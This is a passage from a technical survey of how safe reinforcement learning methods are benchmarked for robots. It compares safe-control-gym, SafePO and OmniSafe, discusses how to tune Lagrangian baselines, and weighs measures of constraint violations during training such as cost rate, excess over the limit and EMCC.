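Here r_b is the ordinary task reward and r_c is the number of constraints satisfied in that step. At α = 0 the learner is rewarded only for the task, and at α = 1 only for satisfying constraints. With the safety coefficient fixed at 0.5, raising α soon reduced violations, but raising it too far quickly ruined task performance. Some intermediate values gave a workable compromise.

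Like any fixed penalty, this formula lets success at the task offset a violation. With α = 0.5, a cart that balances its pole perfectly but sits outside its permitted stretch of track scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.5 in that step. A cart that lets the pole hang but satisfies all three constraints also scores 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues call the mixture naive and argue for handling constraints explicitly. It is still a useful baseline, because a new constrained method should beat the best compromise that any value of α can reach.

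### Scoring the policy that is still learning

Many benchmarks pause training to test the policy without exploration noise. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues instead score the policy as it trains, and most of their reported returns are averages over its last 100 training episodes. They reason that a real system has no separate copy to practice on. A score that excludes exploration therefore misses some of the consequences of training on that system.

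This is the right choice for safe exploration on hardware. A lab that trains in simulation and switches exploration off before deployment has less reason to adopt it. The two kinds of score can differ for the same policy, so a table should be labeled with the kind it contains.

The suite also measures the return a robot loses while learning. For each episode before the learner converges, it subtracts the learner's return from the average return of the best final policy found by any tested method. It then adds up these differences and divides the total by the best policy's average return. A result of 500 means that the learner lost as much return as the best policy would earn in 500 episodes. DMPO lost more than D4PG on all four tasks.

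The measure counts lost performance rather than harm, and its values depend on which methods are compared. If someone publishes a better method, every older method's loss goes up. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues intend this, but it means nobody can copy a figure from one paper into another's table. A lab would have to publish the return from every training episode so that others could recalculate the loss.

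### Giving the controller the equations

Recht's *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018) treats reinforcement learning as optimal control with unknown dynamics. Control engineers usually start with at least an approximate model of the dynamics, and many of their methods require one. A benchmark that provides no such model therefore excludes those methods.

*safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a suite that both control engineers and reinforcement learning researchers can use. It originally had three systems: a cart-pole, a quadrotor drone that moves only up and down, and a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. Each has two kinds of task. In stabilisation, the controller must bring the system to a fixed state and hold it there. In tracking, it must follow a moving target along a path such as a circle or figure of eight. The score is a weighted sum of squared errors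 and control effort. A control engineer minimises this sum and a reinforcement learner maximises its negative, so both can work towards the same goal.

At the start of each episode, the software provides the equations of motion in symbolic form, which a program can differentiate and plan with. For the simplest drone, the equation is:

z̈ = T/m − g

Here z̈ is the upward acceleration, T the thrust, m the mass and g the acceleration due to gravity. A reinforcement learner can ignore this equation and learn by trial and error how the drone responds, while a planning controller can use it to predict where each possible thrust would take the drone.

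Constraints are per-step limits of the form c(x, u) ≤ 0, where x is the state and u is the control input. To keep a cart within one metre of the centre of its track, a lab would write x − 1 ≤ 0 and −x − 1 ≤ 0. Limits on thrust work the same way, with u in place of x. The controller has access to these formulas, so it can plan to satisfy the constraints before it has violated any. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) rates the suite as the most suitable benchmark for the methods it covers, which need such formulas to prove that a system will stay within safe states.

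The suite can also vary the starting state, mass or pole length, add noise or sudden jolts to commands and readings, or push the robot with an outside force such as wind. A configuration file records the settings, and the disturbances are repeatable, so two labs can test their methods under the same conditions.

Labs should check the default settings before counting violations, because keeping the defaults would raise the count for the same controller. *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used the suite in its current form, which includes a drone that flies in three dimensions. It reports that the software replaced the chosen starting states with its own defaults without warning. As a result, the drone began outside its angle limit in about a third of the two-dimensional episodes and two thirds of the three-dimensional ones. The default figure of eight in three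 dimensions also broke the velocity limit on 41 per cent of its steps, so even a drone that followed it perfectly would have committed violations. The study corrected the starting states and scaled the path by 0.7.

### Learning with a flawed model

The most informative experiments in safe-control-gym compare two reinforcement learners, PPO and SAC (Soft Actor-Critic), with GP-MPC, a controller that combines model predictive control (MPC) with a Gaussian process (GP). At every step, the controller uses its model to plan a short sequence of actions that should perform well and satisfy the constraints, carries out only the first action, and then plans again. The Gaussian process, a statistical method, learns the difference between what the model predicted and what the robot did. It also estimates its own uncertainty, and the controller stays further from the constraint limits where that uncertainty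 is high.

Yuan and colleagues gave GP-MPC a model with the wrong parameters. On the cart-pole, it learned to behave almost like a standard controller that had the correct ones. It reached its best performance with about a tenth or less of the data that the reinforcement learners, PPO and SAC, needed. They took around 1,000 seconds of simulated experience just to match GP-MPC's performance before it had learned anything. After enough training, both performed about as well as GP-MPC at stabilising the cart-pole, and PPO also caught up at tracking a path with the drone.

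A separate test on the cart-pole measured the fraction of time each method spent violating a constraint. It included two methods that filter actions. One, based on a control barrier function, uses the equations of motion to keep the system within a safe set of states and learns to correct errors in those equations. The other adds a safety layer to PPO. This layer learns in advance how actions affect the constraints, without using any equations.

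| Method | Starting knowledge | Data needed to reduce violations | Time in violation after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GP-MPC | flawed equations | little | low |
| Learned barrier-function filter | flawed equations | little | similar to GP-MPC |
| PPO with safety layer | pre-trained filter, no equations | much more | similar to GP-MPC |
| PPO | none | fell with training | higher than GP-MPC |

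Comparing only the final policies would have made the first three methods look about equal, because the differences appear during learning. As with GUARD's filters, violations during the safety layer's pre-training should also count.

In another test, the drone had to follow a path that went outside its constraints, so perfect tracking was impossible. GP-MPC gave up some accuracy to stay within the constraints. PPO with a safety layer violated them less than a simpler planning controller with the same kind of flawed model, but it had trouble balancing tracking and safety. A task like this is useful in a benchmark because a method cannot score well on safety just by tracking well.

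The robustness tests on the cart-pole had less clear winners. When the pole's length changed, the methods with a model were more robust than PPO, though training PPO on poles of varying lengths made it more robust. RAP, a learner trained against increasingly strong disturbances to its commands, handled noisy commands well but was less robust to a changed pole. Yuan and colleagues found the model-based controllers no less resilient to noisy commands than PPO or RAP. However, they had made GP-MPC choose actions less often to save computing time, and they suspect this hurt its performance by letting the noise build up. A fair comparison therefore also has to match control frequency, or at least report it.

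### How much of the advantage came from the model

Yuan and colleagues attribute GP-MPC's advantage in data efficiency largely to a reasonable starting model, so the advantage does not show that GP-MPC learns faster. GP-MPC's performance before any training supports their explanation, since the method had not yet collected any data to learn from.

The comparison was less fair to PPO than it looks, because the error in the model is easy to correct. Suppose the model of the simplest drone has a mass 1.5 times the true one. It predicts an acceleration of T/(1.5m) − g, while the real drone accelerates at T/m − g. The difference is T/(3m), which is a straight line through zero as a function of the thrust T. A few measurements are enough to find its slope and correct the model everywhere. PPO has to learn what to do in every state from rewards alone.

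The errors in the cart-pole and the other drone are more complicated, but those equations also had the right form and only wrong parameter values. On a physical robot, the form is often wrong as well. The peg-insertion arm would need a model of friction and contact as the peg scrapes the edge of the hole, and correcting a single mass would not provide one. GP-MPC might still do well on such a task, but results from smooth, contact-free systems with at most six state variables are weak evidence that it would.

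The head start can reasonably be defended. A lab that buys an arm or a drone usually knows roughly what it weighs, and a method that uses this knowledge well will break less equipment. Forcing the method to start from nothing would make the benchmark less realistic. The GP-MPC result is relevant to choosing a complete system for a robot, but it is misleading when used to answer other questions, such as whether one learning algorithm explores more safely than another.

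### Matching or declaring prior knowledge

The simplest way to match prior knowledge is to compare only methods that start with the same kind. *Benchmarking Reinforcement Learning for Safe Robotics*, a University of Toronto thesis, does this by testing only model-free reinforcement learning methods in safe-control-gym. This is fair but leaves out the comparison the suite was built for.

A better option for comparing across the two fields is to give the reinforcement learner the flawed model too. Because the learner cannot plan with the equations directly, a lab can build a simulator from them, pre-train the policy there and then move it to the system with the true parameters. The benchmark would count every method's data and violations only on that system. A lab would do something similar with a real robot. The methods would still not have fully equal access to the model, since a planner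 can differentiate the equations while PPO only samples from them.

The comparison should also include the planning controller with its learning switched off, to show whether any reduction in violations comes mostly from the model or from learning. Repeating the test with larger errors in the model would show how large the errors must be before the advantage disappears. *To Learn or Not to Learn* (2026) proposes a related check, a "knowledge advantage test" that measures how much uncertainty about the model affects control performance, without training a reinforcement learner. A lab could run such a check first to find out whether prior knowledge matters much on its chosen task.

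Where matching is impractical, the lab should declare what each method knew at the start. That includes:

- the equations it received, and each wrong parameter as a multiple of the true value
- the constraints it could read as formulas, and those it had to discover by breaking them
- any data used to build the model, pre-train a filter or tune settings, with the violations that occurred
- the range of any variation in training, such as the pole lengths that PPO practised on

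Exact multiples matter because verbal descriptions of error can be ambiguous. Yuan and colleagues describe their parameters as "overestimated by 150%", which literally means 2.5 times the true values. But their label for the controller, LQR with a superscript of 150%, suggests 1.5 times, the multiple that Brunke and colleagues, from the same lab, had used. A lab repeating the experiment could easily give its controller a much worse model than the original had.

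The second item matters for safety filters in particular. The filters in the Koopman study did not cover every constraint that safe-control-gym scores, so the study reports violations both for the constraints the filters handled and for the full set. Otherwise, readers could mistake a filter's success on some constraints for overall safety.

### A newer suite and the state of the older ones

*Gym4ReaL* (Salaorni, Bonetti and colleagues, 2025) offers six environments based on practical applications: a dam, a lift, a battery in a small electricity grid, currency trading, a town's water supply and a robot arm that picks up metal hinges. The suite adds realism, including historical data for several tasks, but it adds little for comparing safe exploration methods.

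A table in the paper lists the branches of reinforcement learning that each environment can test. It has no category for constrained learning and marks only the trading task as suitable for risk-averse learning. The environments handle physical limits through the reward or through clipping, which replaces an impossible action with the nearest possible one. For example, if the dam's controller tries to release more water than can flow out, the dam releases the maximum and the controller receives a penalty. A lab could record each overflow of the dam as a violation, but it would have to define its own cost signal and limit.

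The arm task is no closer to the peg-insertion problem. The learner picks where to grasp the hinge, and a fixed program moves the joints. An infeasible choice earns a reward of −1. Using a fixed program matches industrial practice, where manufacturers often lock the low-level controls, but it gives the learner no direct control over joint speed or contact force, the quantities that would be most important to limit in a safety test.

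Of the two older suites, only safe-control-gym has had recent maintenance. Ecosyste.ms' *Real-World RL Benchmark Suite*, a directory entry updated in March 2025, gives 11 August 2020 as the date of the latest change to the realworldrl-suite. *A Simulation Suite for Tackling Applied Reinforcement Learning Challenges* (Mankowitz and Dulac-Arnold, 2020) publicly announced the suite the next day. Its instructions still require a MuJoCo licence key and, for one example, a version of TensorFlow from 2019. The fault settings are simple enough that a lab could rebuild them in a current simulator, but its scores would not be comparable with the published ones.

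Safe-control-gym reached version 1.0.0 in October 2024, according to RepositoryStats, and Ecosyste.ms lists further changes up to May 2025. It has also been the basis for a drone competition. Its developers were still presenting it in June 2026, at Ames, Cosner and colleagues' *L4DC’26 Tutorial on Bridging Control and Learning for Safe and Scalable Autonomy*. The tutorial compares control and learning methods on six properties, including the complexity of the model each requires.

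The current code differs from the code behind the 2021 results. Reproducing those results requires a separate branch called "submission", according to the project's instructions in Ecosyste.ms' *safe-control-gym*. A lab that compares a new method with the published curves should run that branch or rerun the baselines in the current version.

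## Running competing algorithms from shared code

After choosing a suite, a lab has to run other people's methods in it, and the quickest way is to take them from a shared library. OpenAI published one, safety-starter-agents, alongside Safety Gym. A group at Peking University has since released two more, SafePO and OmniSafe. Each library contains dozens of small implementation choices, and the same algorithm can pass a safety test in one library and fail it in another.

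### One update of the penalty

Lagrangian methods are a good place to see how this happens. After each batch of training episodes, the code adjusts the multiplier λ, the weight on cost. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods* gives the rule as:

new λ = max(0, λ + η × (C − d))

C is the average cost per episode and η is the multiplier's learning rate. Suppose the peg-insertion arm has d = 25, η = 0.01 and a starting λ of 0.5.

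| Update | Average cost C | C − d | New λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | +20 | 0.70 |
| 2 | 35 | +10 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 20 | −5 | 0.75 |

An action's advantage is how much more reward or cost it brings than the policy's average from the same state. The code in SafePO's *Lagrangian Methods* combines the reward advantage A_r and the cost advantage A_c as (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ), so a higher λ gives cost more weight. If pushing harder has a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3, the result is 0.33 at λ = 0.5, and training makes hard pushes more likely, but at λ = 0.7 it is −0.06, and training makes them less likely.

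A second programmer might follow the same formula but divide every cost by 25 to keep the numbers small, leaving η unchanged. The first update then raises λ by 0.008 instead of 0.2. The cost advantage also shrinks by a factor of 25, so the penalty on a hard push grows 625 times more slowly.

The optimiser, the routine that turns an error into a step, matters as much. SafePO starts λ at 0.001 and updates it using Adam with a learning rate of 0.035. Adam rescales its steps so that the first is about as large as the learning rate, regardless of the size of the error. After one update λ is about 0.036, whether the average cost was 26 or 400. The plain rule, with the same learning rate and an average cost of 45, would raise λ to 0.701.

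Starting values vary even more. *RECREG* (2026), which tests a different safety method on small grid-like problems and an Atari game, starts the multiplier of its Lagrangian baselines at 10 or 100. At λ = 10, SafePO's formula would give reward only an eleventh of the total weight. The starting value partly determines the results for safe exploration. Ji and colleagues, who released SafePO with Safety-Gymnasium, explain that a high value makes exploration safer but may stop the robot from learning the task, while a low one delays the search for safe behaviour.

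Some choices, such as network size and batch size, are separate from the penalty. A larger neural network can represent a more complicated policy but may need more data to learn it. The batch size sets how often the code measures cost. If λ changes once per batch, a run of 10 million steps has 500 updates with batches of 20,000 steps and 333 with batches of 30,000.

PPO also needs a stopping rule, because it makes many passes over each batch. SafePO allows up to 40 passes and sets a target for how far the policy's action probabilities may shift. A looser target lets the policy change more before cost is measured again, which probably makes it easier to overshoot the cost limit.

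A common remedy for overshooting is a PID controller, which adjusts λ using the current error and its trend as well as the accumulated error, but it adds its own settings. In a test with several simultaneous constraints, *LOCU* (2026) found that only a narrow range of these settings kept costs reasonably steady near their limits.

### OmniSafe and the older libraries

*OmniSafe* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a library with four families of algorithms. On-policy methods learn only from fresh experience, while off-policy methods also reuse older experience. Model-based methods learn to predict the effects of the robot's actions, and offline methods learn from a stored log without acting.

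A layer called the adapter sits between the algorithm and the simulated robot, collecting experience and presenting it in the form the algorithm expects. A researcher can switch from an ordinary CMDP to the version in which the robot observes its remaining cost allowance by replacing the adapter and leaving most of the other code unchanged. Wrappers make smaller changes, such as rescaling actions or repeating each one for several steps. This design makes it easy to treat every method the same way, but two labs using an identical algorithm file can still run different experiments if their wrappers differ.

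OmniSafe can run many copies of an environment at once and split training across several processes, which regularly combine their updates. A user can run a preset configuration file, or override its values in a short program or on the command line. OmniSafe's *On-Policy Algorithms* recommends running on-policy methods on CPUs rather than GPUs because the developers tested them that way, so using the preset alone does not guarantee that a user will reproduce the published results.

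That page reports 20 methods on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and 10 million training steps. One version of PPO has an average cost of exactly 25.00, with no spread, on five of the eight navigation tasks. It belongs to a family called early termination, so each episode probably ended when the cost reached the limit. If so, these costs don't show that the robot learned to avoid violations.

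OmniSafe standardises algorithms but not robots or hardware tests, and its published results all come from simulation. A lab with a real robot arm could reuse the learning code, but would have to supply its own safety limits, reset procedure and emergency stop.

| Library | Algorithms | Structure | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI starter code (2019) | 5, of which 2 ignore cost | companion code to the Safety Gym paper | depends on an obsolete version of TensorFlow |
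| SafePO (2023) | 16, including methods for several learners | one file per algorithm | fewer tools for adding new environments |
| OmniSafe (2023) | four families | shared modules | behaviour depends on several layers of code |

SafePO's single files suit a researcher who wants to check an algorithm line by line against the original paper, while OmniSafe is more convenient for running many methods under common settings. OmniSafe's *Features*, in its own comparison, reports that automatic tests cover 97 per cent of OmniSafe's code and 91 per cent of SafePO's. Such tests catch programming errors but not a badly chosen learning rate.

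### The same algorithm in different libraries

Ji and colleagues ran several algorithms in SafePO and in older libraries, including OpenAI's and RL-Safety-Algorithms, and OmniSafe's results cover some of the same tasks. Each cell in the table gives return as a share of PPO's return, followed by average cost per episode. The cost limit is 25 throughout.

| Task and method | SafePO | OmniSafe | OpenAI starter code | RL-Safety-Algorithms |
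|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal, CPO | 0.78 / 27 | 0.80 / 29 | 0.81 / 50 | 0.28 / 51 |
| Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.47 / 38 | 0.51 / 26 | 0.66 / 19 | – |
| Car Goal, CPO | 0.78 / 41 | 0.76 / 43 | 0.94 / 62 | 0.46 / 31 |
| Car Goal, PPO-Lagrangian | 0.43 / 10 | 0.40 / 22 | 0.52 / 13 | – |

These are the level 1 tasks. The OmniSafe shares use OmniSafe's own PPO results, and the costs for the two older libraries were converted from multiples of the limit.

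SafePO and OmniSafe give closely matching results for CPO. This is reassuring, but it would be stronger evidence if the two libraries didn't share several authors. Their results for PPO-Lagrangian match less well. The returns are similar, but SafePO's cost is about 12 higher in one comparison and about 12 lower in the other. These differences may be noise, because OmniSafe reports a standard deviation of more than 30 for both costs.

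OpenAI's code and SafePO rank PPO-Lagrangian and CPO differently on Point Goal. In OpenAI's code, PPO-Lagrangian meets the cost limit while CPO has twice the permitted cost, so PPO-Lagrangian ranks first. In SafePO, CPO has both the higher return and the lower cost. A lab that chose the higher-ranked algorithm as the baseline for a new method would therefore pick a different one depending on which library it used.

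Several differences in the settings could contribute. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists Safety Gym's defaults, which may not be the exact values used for the results above.

| Setting | SafePO | OmniSafe | Safety Gym defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per batch | 20,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 |
| Hidden layers, Point and Car | two of 64 units | in preset file | two of 256 units |
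| PPO-Lagrangian's policy learning rate | 0.0003 | in preset file | 0.0004 |
| PPO-Lagrangian's target for policy change | 0.02 | in preset file | 0.01 |

Nobody has changed these one at a time, so the cause of the reversal is unknown. OpenAI's code also omits the usual rescaling of sensor readings and rewards, according to SourcePulse's project summary, *safety-starter-agents*.

Ji and colleagues conclude that SafePO performs as well as or better than the other libraries. For PPO-Lagrangian, this depends on the metric. They divide average return by average cost over ten tasks, which gives 0.64 for SafePO and 0.41 for OpenAI's code. But SafePO's version exceeded the cost limit on three of the ten tasks, and OpenAI's on two. A method can keep raising its ratio by cutting costs that are already well under the limit.

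Implementations of the same algorithm can give different results even without constraints. When OmniSafe's developers compared its plain PPO with the versions in two general-purpose libraries, a simulated ant scored 4,296 in OmniSafe, 2,607 in Tianshou and 1,781 in Stable-Baselines3. A simulated swimmer scored lower in OmniSafe than in Stable-Baselines3, with 113 against 274. A new safety method built on a better implementation of PPO could therefore beat its baseline without being any better at safety. *SteinGate* (2026) addresses this by comparing its method, which builds on TRPO, with some baselines built on TRPO and others built on PPO.

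### Tuning as part of the test

Even with shared code, a lab must decide how to tune each method's hyperparameters. *EigenSafe* (2025) used the same values for all its baselines and changed their algorithms as little as possible. Shared values are simple and easy to report, but a learning rate that suits one method may make another perform badly. A lab should instead try the same number of settings for each method, with the same training length and number of seeds, and use one rule to choose the best. A sensible rule is to take the setting with the highest return among those that meet the cost limit.

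Giving every method the same number of tuning trials puts PID methods at a disadvantage, because ten trials cover their three settings less thoroughly than they cover a single setting. That seems acceptable, since a lab tuning on a real robot would also have to run every extra trial.

*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states its rule for choosing the upper bound on the penalty multiplier, so others can repeat the choice. It tries eight fixed multipliers from 0.3 to 1,000 on a subset of the training tasks, then sets the bound at the largest value up to which return stays above 75 per cent of the return with no penalty. The bound is 1 in the simplest environment and 30 in two others, so a single default would have been badly wrong in at least one environment.

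Reporting that an experiment used a library's default settings may not be enough to identify their values. Ji and colleagues list 0.01 for one of the three settings of SafePO's PID method. A later paper lists 0.1 for the same setting, despite reporting that it used SafePO's defaults. The library may have changed, or one table may contain a typing error. A lab should publish its full configuration file and the version of the code it used.

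### Baselines with a cost limit of zero

That later paper, *SB-TRPO* (Wagner, Kanwar and Ong, 2025), is a useful test of what counts as a fair baseline. It proposes a method for cases where no violation is acceptable. Each update requires a fixed fraction of the largest available cost reduction and uses the remaining freedom to raise reward. The paper compares this method with ten from SafePO's code, all with the cost limit set to zero.

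They set the limit to zero because, in their view, a safety-critical system has no acceptable number of catastrophic failures. They see a limit such as 25 as a tuning parameter that has been made part of the problem definition. SB-TRPO also cannot aim for an arbitrary positive limit, so zero was the only limit that every method in the comparison could share.

A zero limit changes how a Lagrangian method works. With d = 0, the update becomes λ + η × C. C is never negative, so the penalty can rise but never fall, as Wagner and colleagues point out. If the peg-insertion arm starts badly, it carries the resulting penalty for the rest of training, however gently it later pushes. The method still runs, but it loses the correction that normally lets it recover from too much caution.

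The next table compares their results on the harder, level 2 version of Point Goal with OmniSafe's results at a limit of 25. Each cell gives return, then cost.

| Method | Limit of 25 (OmniSafe) | Limit of 0 (Wagner and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.5 / 41 | −1.5 / 9 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 4.6 / 26 | 0.1 / 17 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.0 / 41 | 2.8 / 42 |
| SB-TRPO | – | 2.4 / 18 |

The runs come from different libraries and the second set was twice as long, so only large differences are meaningful. At the lower limit, CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian became safer but almost stopped doing the task, while PPO-Lagrangian hardly changed. Adam may explain PPO-Lagrangian's result because it responds mostly to the direction of the error. A cost in the forties is too high under either limit, so λ would climb at about the same pace. No method, including SB-TRPO, came close to zero cost on this task.

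Wagner and colleagues checked whether the zero limit was holding the baselines back by rerunning them with a limit of 15. On the easier tasks, the baselines became less safe with little gain in return. On the harder ones, their returns rose modestly, but they became clearly less safe. This answers part of the objection, but the tuning was still unequal. The baselines kept the defaults from SafePO, a library whose published results use a limit of 25, while SB-TRPO's one new setting was lightly tuned between 0.6 and 0.9. That tuning alone probably doesn't explain SB-TRPO's lead, since SB-TRPO mostly outperformed the baselines across that range.

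The Lagrangian baselines are running outside their intended conditions, because the test disables part of how they work and their settings come from a much easier version of the problem. The comparison still fairly shows which of these programs, used as supplied, does best when every violation counts as failure. It doesn't show that Lagrangian methods are poor at strict safety in general. Testing that would require a separate search over the baselines' starting values and learning rates with the limit set to zero.

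*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead raised the limit to 0.5 for a comparison with CPO and PPO-Lagrangian, because both seemed to struggle with small limits. CPO then roughly met the limit on two of the tasks, but PPO-Lagrangian did not stabilize on either. Running the baselines at both the strict limit and a looser one, and scoring every run against the strict limit, would show whether a method fails because of the limit or the task.

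Wagner and colleagues assume training happens in simulation or an equally contained setting and exclude safe exploration, so they rank only final policies.

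## Counting violations during training

A lab can count violations during training in several ways, and the choice often changes which run is rated safer. In the table, C is the cost of one episode, d is the cost limit, and each unsafe step adds 1 to C.

| Measure | Calculation | For the peg-insertion arm |
|---|---|---|
| Total violations | sum of all costs in training | number of over-force steps |
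| Cost rate | total ÷ number of training steps | share of steps above the force limit |
| Excess over the limit | sum of max(0, C − d) over all episodes | over-force steps beyond the 25 allowed per attempt |
| Time to last violation | training step of the last violation | when the arm last pushed too hard |
| Worst single violation | largest reading beyond the safe value | highest force at the wrist |

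### The case for the cost rate

Ray and colleagues recommend the cost rate because it covers everything the robot did while learning, which they consider better than scoring separate test episodes. They also find it more intuitive than the total cost and more useful for comparing runs of different lengths.

The cost rate has a simple link to the cost limit. Total cost equals the cost rate times the number of steps, and dividing by the number of episodes gives:

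average training cost per episode = cost rate × average episode length

A run therefore stayed within the limit on average if cost rate × episode length ≤ d. With d = 25 and episodes of 1,000 steps, the highest acceptable cost rate is 0.025 per step.

But an average can leave out a lot of detail. The next table shows three invented runs of the peg-insertion arm, each with 1,000 episodes of 1,000 steps.

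| | Steady | Early burst | Oscillating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per episode | 25 throughout | 250 in the first 100, then 0 | 50 for 100 episodes, 0 for the next 100, and so on |
| Total violations | 25,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Cost rate | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.025 |
| Excess over d = 25 | 0 | 22,500 | 12,500 |
| Last episode with a violation | 1,000 | 100 | 900 |

Ray and colleagues admit that the cost rate cannot distinguish a steady run from an oscillating one, which they consider clearly worse. Lagrangian methods are prone to oscillation because their multiplier λ lags behind the cost. The multiplier peaks just as the cost falls back to the limit, and the heavy penalty then pushes the cost well below the limit. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) describes this lag as a quarter of a cycle and greatly reduces the oscillations with a PID controller.

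The choice between the steady run and the early burst depends on the robot. Ray and colleagues count all costs, not only the excess, because they expect equal sums of cost to carry about equal risk. That is reasonable if each violation carries an independent risk of damage. If each over-force step had a 1 in 100,000 chance of stripping a gear, all three runs would have the same 22 per cent chance of stripping at least one.

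It is less reasonable if damage builds up within an attempt. The arm acts a hundred times a second, so 25 over-force steps last a quarter of a second and 250 last two and a half seconds. A motor that overheats after two seconds of continuous overload would survive the steady run but could burn out in the first attempt of the early burst. If the motor survived, the arm would stop pushing too hard after 100 attempts, or about 17 minutes.

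### Excess, cancellation and long runs

The excess takes only the positive part of C − d so that clean episodes cannot cancel out bad ones. For the early burst, a plain sum of C − d is 100 × 225 − 900 × 25 = 0, even though 100 episodes exceeded d. *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (2020) distinguishes the plain sum from the sum of positive parts, and Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, argue that behaviour which relies on cancellation is not safe in practice. The condition "cost rate × episode length ≤ d" allows the same cancellation, because it holds exactly when the plain sum is zero or less.

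Müller and colleagues also give an algorithm whose excess, counted without cancellation, grows at most roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. Quadrupling the episodes roughly doubles the bound, so the average excess per episode shrinks. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) explains what such a bound guarantees. If the total excess is 22,500, at most 100 episodes can have exceeded the limit by 225 or more, since 100 × 225 = 22,500. Most episodes in a long run are therefore close to safe, but this isn't guaranteed for every episode because the learner has to try unknown actions.

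A single total still does not show whether a few episodes were far over the limit or many were slightly over. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) splits it into the share of training episodes above the limit and their average excess. These are 10 per cent and 225 for the early burst, and 50 per cent and 25 for the oscillating run. All these figures depend on the limit, d. A run with a cost of 24 in every episode has no excess at d = 25 but a total excess of 14,000 at d = 10.

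The cost rate also depends on when the lab stops training. Suppose the arm commits 10,000 violations in its first 100,000 steps, for a cost rate of 0.1. If it then runs for another 900,000 steps without a violation, the rate falls to 0.01, even though the early violations did just as much damage. Ray and colleagues concede that a much longer run could "average away" a bad start.

The total stays at 10,000 in this example, but a lab can keep a total low by stopping training early. Publishing both the total and the number of training steps removes the ambiguity.

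A plot of the rolling rate, which covers only recent steps, also helps. With a window of 10,000 steps, it would drop from 0.1 to zero by step 110,000, while the ordinary cost rate would still be 0.05 at step 200,000. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) plots both rates for a learner whose conditions keep changing. The rolling rate shows bursts of violations when the learner meets unfamiliar conditions. The paper's proposed method had fewer violations early in training, but its advantage shrank later.

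### Long and short violations

A robot that brushes against a hazard 50 times can have the same total of violations as one that stays in it for 50 steps. Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024), in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, propose a measure that distinguishes the two cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). They regard a long stay as more harmful than several short visits, and they think short visits are more useful for learning because they show where the boundary is.

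The calculation has five steps:

1. Divide training into thirds, so that good behaviour later cannot hide a bad start.
2. In each episode, find the longest unbroken streak of unsafe steps and divide it by the length of the episode.
3. Group the episodes into rollouts, the batches of experience that the learner collects between updates, and keep the highest value in each rollout.
4. If the worst cases matter most, keep only the worst share of rollouts, such as the worst tenth.
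5. Average the remaining values within each third.

Suppose a rollout contains three attempts by the peg-insertion arm, with longest streaks of 8, 40 and 200 steps out of 1,000. The rollout scores 0.2. If the only other rollout in that third scores 0.1, the EMCC is 0.15.

Eckel and colleagues tested five methods on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and on a small task of their own, Circle2D. In Circle2D, the learner starts to the right of a circular area and earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre. Each step in contact with the forbidden part of the circle adds 1 to the cost, but a corridor on the far side lets the learner approach the centre safely. The learner can enter the forbidden part at levels 1 to 3 but not at level 0. Levels 2 and 3 also add notches in the circle where a learner may settle for a mediocre reward. Episodes last up to 50 steps, and the cost limit is 5.

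The table gives the results for level 3, averaged over three seeds. SAC-Lag adds a Lagrangian penalty to SAC, SAC-LB replaces that penalty with a smooth barrier, and WCSAC limits the average cost of the worst half of outcomes.

| Method | EMCC, first third | EMCC, middle third | EMCC, last third | Cost rate | Final cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 9.00 |
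| CPO | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.20 | 0.11 | 8.28 |
| SAC-Lag | 0.59 | 0.37 | 0.47 | 0.19 | 6.29 |
| SAC-LB | 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0 |
| WCSAC | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, about 5.5 unsafe steps per full-length episode. CPO's unsafe streaks were much shorter, especially late in training, so Eckel and colleagues conclude that it explored more safely. But a lab that wants a safe policy at the end would still choose WCSAC, because its final policy had almost no cost, while CPO's broke the limit.

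TRPO-Lagrangian has the lowest EMCC in the last two thirds, although it went straight through the forbidden area. Its final policy took 9 unsafe steps per episode, and 9 out of 50 is 0.18, almost exactly its EMCC. A robot that crosses a hazard by the shortest route has a short streak every time. Eckel and colleagues reply that readers can spot this by also checking the cost curve, where the cost stays flat and above the limit.

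Cost rate and EMCC rank SAC-Lag and TRPO-Lagrangian in opposite orders on Safety-Gymnasium's Point Circle task. SAC-Lag had the higher cost rate (0.33 against 0.17) but the lower EMCC in every third of training (0.21 against 0.58 in the last). Whether SAC-Lag was safer depends on the hazard. Frequent breaks between violations help an overheating motor, but several short collisions with a person are no better than one long one.

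Part of that gap may come from how EMCC handles rollouts. Eckel and colleagues used 20 episodes per rollout for TRPO-Lagrangian on this task and one for SAC-Lag, and the highest of 20 values tends to be higher than a single value. If one episode in 100 contains a long streak, about 18 per cent of 20-episode rollouts will include one, compared with 1 per cent of single-episode rollouts. The same bias works against CPO on Circle2D, so its lead over WCSAC may be larger than it looks.

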